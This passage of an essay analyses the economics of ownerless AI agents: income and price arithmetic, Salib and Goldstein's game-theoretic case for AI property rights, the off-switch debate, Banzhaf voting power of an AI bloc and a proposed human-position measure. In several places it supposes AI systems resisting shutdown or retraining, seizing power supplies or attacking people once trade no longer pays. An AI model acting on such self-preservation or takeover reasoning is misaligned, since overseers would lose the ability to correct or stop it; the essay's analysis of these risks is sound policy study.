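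Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, all of which goes to people. Ownerless agents then help it grow to 1,000, and their share of income rises from zero to 50%. People now receive 500, five times as much as before. A 30% tax on the agents' half would raise another 150, more than the whole economy used to produce.

The usual reply is that the supply of some things people need can't grow tenfold. Kulveit and colleagues, like Korinek, worry that AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, which could make necessities unaffordable even as total output grows.

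Whether people end up worse off depends on how much the prices of food, housing and energy rise. Suppose people used to spend 30 of an income of 100 on these and 70 on everything else. If everything else halves in price, it costs them 35. With an income of 500 and no transfers from the tax, they can still afford everything they used to buy unless the price of food, housing and energy rises more than 15.5-fold (15.5 × 30 + 35 = 500). Someone with the same spending pattern whose income has only doubled is worse off once those prices rise more than 5.5-fold.

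As in Korinek's model, much depends on who owns the land. If people own it, the 500 already includes their higher rents.

Adjusting GDP for inflation might not show that necessities had become unaffordable, because the adjustment covers everything the economy sells. A large fall in the price of computing could offset a large rise in the price of food, even though agents might be the main buyers of computing and people would still need food.

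Even a fivefold rise in income wouldn't compensate someone who cares mainly about who shapes the future. The outcome of an auction for land or a contest for political influence depends on how much money each side has relative to the other, and economic growth alone doesn't change that ratio.

### Could property rights for AI make people safer?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. The proposal is for future systems that are at least as capable as people and have goals that people don't share. The argument is about human safety and doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

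Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the system has the wrong goals, the company does best by shutting it down or retraining it, and the system does best by resisting. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these illustrative payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
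| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each from peace.

A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Courts can enforce small deals, though. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other cheated. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and more trades follow.

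The model doesn't discount future trades. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed, but if the discount is too high, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction r less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/r, which is more than 5,000 only if r is below 0.06%. With daily trades, that allows a discount of about 20% a year, so even a fairly impatient trader would keep the peace. With one trade a year, the yearly discount would have to be below 0.06%, and almost nobody is that patient. Any risk that trade will break down raises r, though growing gains from trade would offset this.

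Trust also matters, because each side should still attack if it is sure the other will. If peace is worth 10,000 to each side, a side does better by trading as long as it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below 83%. If peace is worth only 5,100, that limit falls to 9%. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would build trust by signaling that people intend to cooperate.

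People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable even if AI were better at everything. Suppose an AI system could repair a server in one chip-hour, but could earn $50 by using that chip-hour for something else. Paying a person $20 for the repair would save it $30, even if the person took all day.

The case for trade holds if the AI system is short of chips, because people don't need AI chips to live. It fails if the system is short of energy, because people use energy too, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the system would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply. Whether energy is scarce therefore matters both to this argument and to whether people benefit from a larger economy.

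They also accept that rights could backfire. An AI system might trade peacefully, use its wealth to become more powerful, and attack people once it had nothing to gain from them and little to fear. To prevent this, they would deny AI systems the right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. The law could also ban them from buying weapons or political influence.

The main objections are about control. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch (2026)*, some experts worry that AI rights would outlaw the off-switch people need in an emergency. The paper proposes balancing AI rights against human rights through due process, as courts already do when human rights conflict. Such an AI system would fail the control test if one agency could switch it off on its own authority, but it could count as ownerless if the agency needed a court's permission, because no single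 body could then stop it alone.

*Against Coercion (2026)* goes further than Salib and Goldstein by proposing that an AI system should have an inalienable right to own its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the computing it needs to exist. That would give AI systems more security but weaken enforcement, since a court couldn't take the computing as a penalty.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. Their proposals include restricting AI ownership of assets, although they expect such limits to be costly and probably temporary. The disagreement is partly about which danger is greater. Salib and Goldstein want to prevent a war, and in their peaceful outcome AI systems gradually gain resources through trade. If AI systems gained enough this way, the result would be relative disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues consider an enormous loss even if people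 live comfortably.

If Salib and Goldstein are right, a law that raised the ownerless share could reduce the risk that people lose everything. The share would still matter in their model, because peace lasts only while people can inflict losses on an attacker or offer something worth buying. It would be a warning of a possible threshold, but a rise from 5% to 10% wouldn't necessarily mean that people were twice as excluded.

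### When 10% is a third of the power

A bloc's share of the votes can also differ from its power over the outcome. Suppose two human blocs each hold 45% of the votes, a bloc of ownerless agents holds the other 10%, and a proposal needs more than half to pass. Any two blocs can pass a proposal together but none can alone, so the agents have as much voting power as either human bloc.

The four winning combinations are the three possible pairs and all three blocs together. Both blocs in a pair are decisive, because the pair loses if either leaves, but none is decisive when all three vote together, because any two can win without the third. That makes six decisive votes, two for each bloc. Each bloc's Banzhaf index, which is its share of all the decisive votes, is therefore one third, so the ownerless agents have as much voting power as a bloc more than four times their size.

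Small changes can take that power away.

| Human blocs | Ownerless bloc | Votes needed | Ownerless agents' Banzhaf index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% and 45% | 10% | More than 50% | 1/3 |
| 49.5% and 49.5% | 1% | More than 50% | 1/3 |
| 51% and 39% | 10% | More than 50% | 0 |
| 45% and 45% | 10% | At least 67% | 0 |
| Nine blocs of 10% | 10% | More than 50% | 1/10 |

A small ownerless bloc is powerful when two human blocs are evenly matched and neither has a majority. It has no power when one human bloc can win alone, or when the threshold for winning is so high that the human blocs need each other but not the ownerless bloc. With many equal blocs, its power equals its share.

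The index treats every combination of blocs as equally likely, but in real politics some are more likely than others. The ownerless agents decide every vote if the two human blocs never cooperate, and none if both blocs refuse to deal with them. The agents also have to vote together, because if they split evenly, each side has exactly 50% and nothing passes. Copies of one agent might coordinate easily, which Salib and Goldstein give as a reason to deny AI systems a right to copy themselves.

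The voting example applies most directly to companies and DAOs, where votes depend on holdings. An agent with a tiny share of the world's wealth could hold the deciding 10% of the votes in one of them. But in most markets, a buyer with 10% of the money can usually buy only about 10% of the goods. The exceptions are chokepoints, where a supplier that everyone depends on can have far more influence than its wealth suggests, whether or not it has an owner.

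### A weighted measure

A better measure would count how much of the economy people can still direct and benefit from. Give every agent two scores between 0 and 1. Its direction score, d, is the fraction of its decisions that people could change in practice. Its benefit score, b, is the fraction of its gains, after running costs, that reaches people through profits, taxes or gifts. If w is the agent's share of all wealth, then:

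human position = sum of w × (d + b) / 2

An agent adds its whole share of wealth to the total if a person fully directs and profits from it, half if it pays its launcher all its profit but takes no orders, and nothing if no one directs or benefits from it. Counting only the direction and benefit that a particular group has shows how that group is doing.

In three invented economies, agents manage all the wealth and do nearly all the work. Ownerless agents hold 10% of the wealth in each. Nobody can direct these agents, but they pay 30% of their gains in tax, which the government spends on people outside the richest 1%. People own the other 90% of the wealth and receive all the profit from it.

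- With **active owners**, people can change 90% of their agents' decisions, and the richest 1% own 20% of all human-owned wealth.
- With **owners in name**, the wealth is just as widely spread, but people can change only 10% of the decisions.
- With **few owners**, people can again change 90% of their agents' decisions, but the richest 1% own 95% of human-owned wealth.

With active owners, direction is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and benefit is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 93%. The average is 87%.

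| | Active owners | Owners in name | Few owners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownerless share of wealth | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Labour's share of income | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Richest 1%'s share of human-owned wealth | 20% | 20% | 95% |
| Direction, everyone | 81% | 9% | 81% |
| Benefit, everyone | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Human position, everyone | 87% | 51% | 87% |
| Human position, outside the richest 1% | 70% | 41% | 6% |

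The ownerless share is the same in all three economies. The human position score for everyone distinguishes the economy with owners in name only from the other two, but only the score for people outside the richest 1% distinguishes the economy with few owners from the one with active owners.

Labour's share of income doesn't distinguish these economies either. It is low in all three because agents do the work, but where owners are active, most people have capital to live on. Similarly, in Restrepo's model labour's share tends to zero while wages hold up.

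Labour's share does have two advantages. The data already exist, and Kulveit and colleagues report that the share has been around 60% of US GDP for over a century. It also gives some idea of how much the economy still needs people, which affects their bargaining power. The weighted measure covers only wealth, so it would miss the loss of that power.

Ownership concentration is higher in the economy with few owners, but it is the same in the other two and so can't distinguish them. It also wouldn't show a steady transfer of wealth to ownerless agents if the richest 1% kept the same fraction of what people still owned.

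Giving direction and benefit equal weight is a value judgement. Someone who cares only about income would compare the benefit scores for everyone and find no difference between the three economies, while someone concerned only with control would compare 81% with 9%. Publishing both scores would let readers choose their own weights. Neither score measures living standards, so a statistical office would also need to track what a typical person can afford.

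The direction score would be the hardest to collect. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, but an owner who leaves decisions to an agent may still be able to overrule it. A more direct test would be to pick 100 of an agent's decisions at random, ask the owner to reverse each one, and count how many reversals take effect before the decision becomes irreversible. Even a perfect result could mislead if the owner relies on the same agent to explain which decisions are worth reversing.
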